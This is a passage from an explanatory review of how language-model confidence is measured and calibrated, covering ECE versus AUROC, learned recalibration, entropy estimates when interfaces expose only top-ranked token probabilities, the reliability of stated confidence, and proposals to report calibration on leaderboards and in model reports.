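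They also found that larger models had lower average uncertainty and higher accuracy, and concluded that larger models tend to be better calibrated. This conclusion does not follow, because uncertainty can fall faster than the error rate.

Using labelled answers to learn how to convert scores into probabilities of being right removes most of the calibration error. Srey and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this. For token entropy with Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, it reduced ECE from 53.5% to 6.0%, while AUROC barely changed, from 73.5% to 73.9%. The original ECE mostly reflected the scale of the score, which was easy to change.

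The neural network can also reshape or reverse the scale, which sometimes improves the ranking greatly. With Gemma 2 9B on PopQA, a question set with many obscure subjects, it raised the AUROC of one score based on internal activations from 17.5% to 82.2%, close to the 82.5% that reversing the original score would have given.

Another of their experiments shows that ECE can fall even when AUROC gets worse. They corrupted half of the training labels for Ministral 3 8B on a set of science questions. The average ECE of the ten scores still fell by 22.3 percentage points, compared with 26.7 points with clean labels. But average AUROC fell by 14.7 points, whereas clean labels raised it by 5.5. On TriviaQA, ECE fell further with the corrupted labels than with the clean ones.

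### Measuring confidence in closed models

Most of these scores need token probabilities, which commercial interfaces may hide or return only in part. Suppose an interface returns only the five most probable tokens, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, leaving 0.15 unreported. Rescaling the five to sum to one gives an entropy of 1.33 bits. None of the missing tokens can have a probability above 0.02, so the true entropy is at least 2.19 bits. If the missing probability is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens, the entropy is 4.24 bits.

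Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that interfaces are becoming more opaque and that text alone is a poor substitute for token probabilities. They asked models from four families about well-known facts, strange but true facts, invented things and things nobody could know. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, so the models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757 on the pooled results, but it failed on citations because invented references had lower entropy than real ones.

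The result for stated confidence probably depends on the choice of questions. The models were most confident about plausible but made-up things, such as a syndrome with an invented name. On ordinary trivia, Srey and colleagues found that stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Gemma 2 9B. If users might ask about things that do not exist, developers should include such questions in the test.

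Mason and Anand also prove, under their assumptions, that someone who sees only the text of a response cannot reliably tell a plausible invention from a fact that is impractical to check. Repeated sampling provides more evidence than a single response, since invented details may change from one sample to the next. It does not help when the model repeats the same mistake, as GPT-4o mini did with "AFC".

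Sampling also makes the estimates noisy. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with 0.2, so the true entropy is 0.72 bits. With five samples, the average estimate is 0.55 bits, and in 33% of cases all five agree, giving an estimate of zero. With ten samples, all of them agree in 11% of cases, but each question then requires ten calls to the model.

Sampling temperature also affects entropy. Van Buuren used 0.7, whereas Rathnasuriya and Yang used 1.0 for their repeated samples. If the two answers are single tokens, a temperature of 0.7 changes their probabilities from 0.80 and 0.20 to about 0.88 and 0.12, which lowers entropy to 0.53 bits even without sampling error.

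Developers can see their own models' probabilities, so they could publish calibration results that outsiders cannot easily reproduce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no such results in the nine model reports they reviewed, though they describe their review as an illustration, not a complete survey, and name OpenAI's GPT-4 report as an earlier exception. Most of the benchmarks in the nine reports use multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics or code, so each answer is already marked right or wrong and only the model's confidence is missing.

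Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want leaderboards to add a column for calibration, and reviewers to treat its absence as a gap in the method. They also discuss a proposal by Kalai and colleagues to penalize confident mistakes more than "I don't know", which would change the benchmark score itself. For free-text answers, a calibration column would have to specify the confidence score, how it is converted to a probability, how answers are judged correct and how refusals are treated. Without these details, two developers could publish very different ECEs for the same model and answers.
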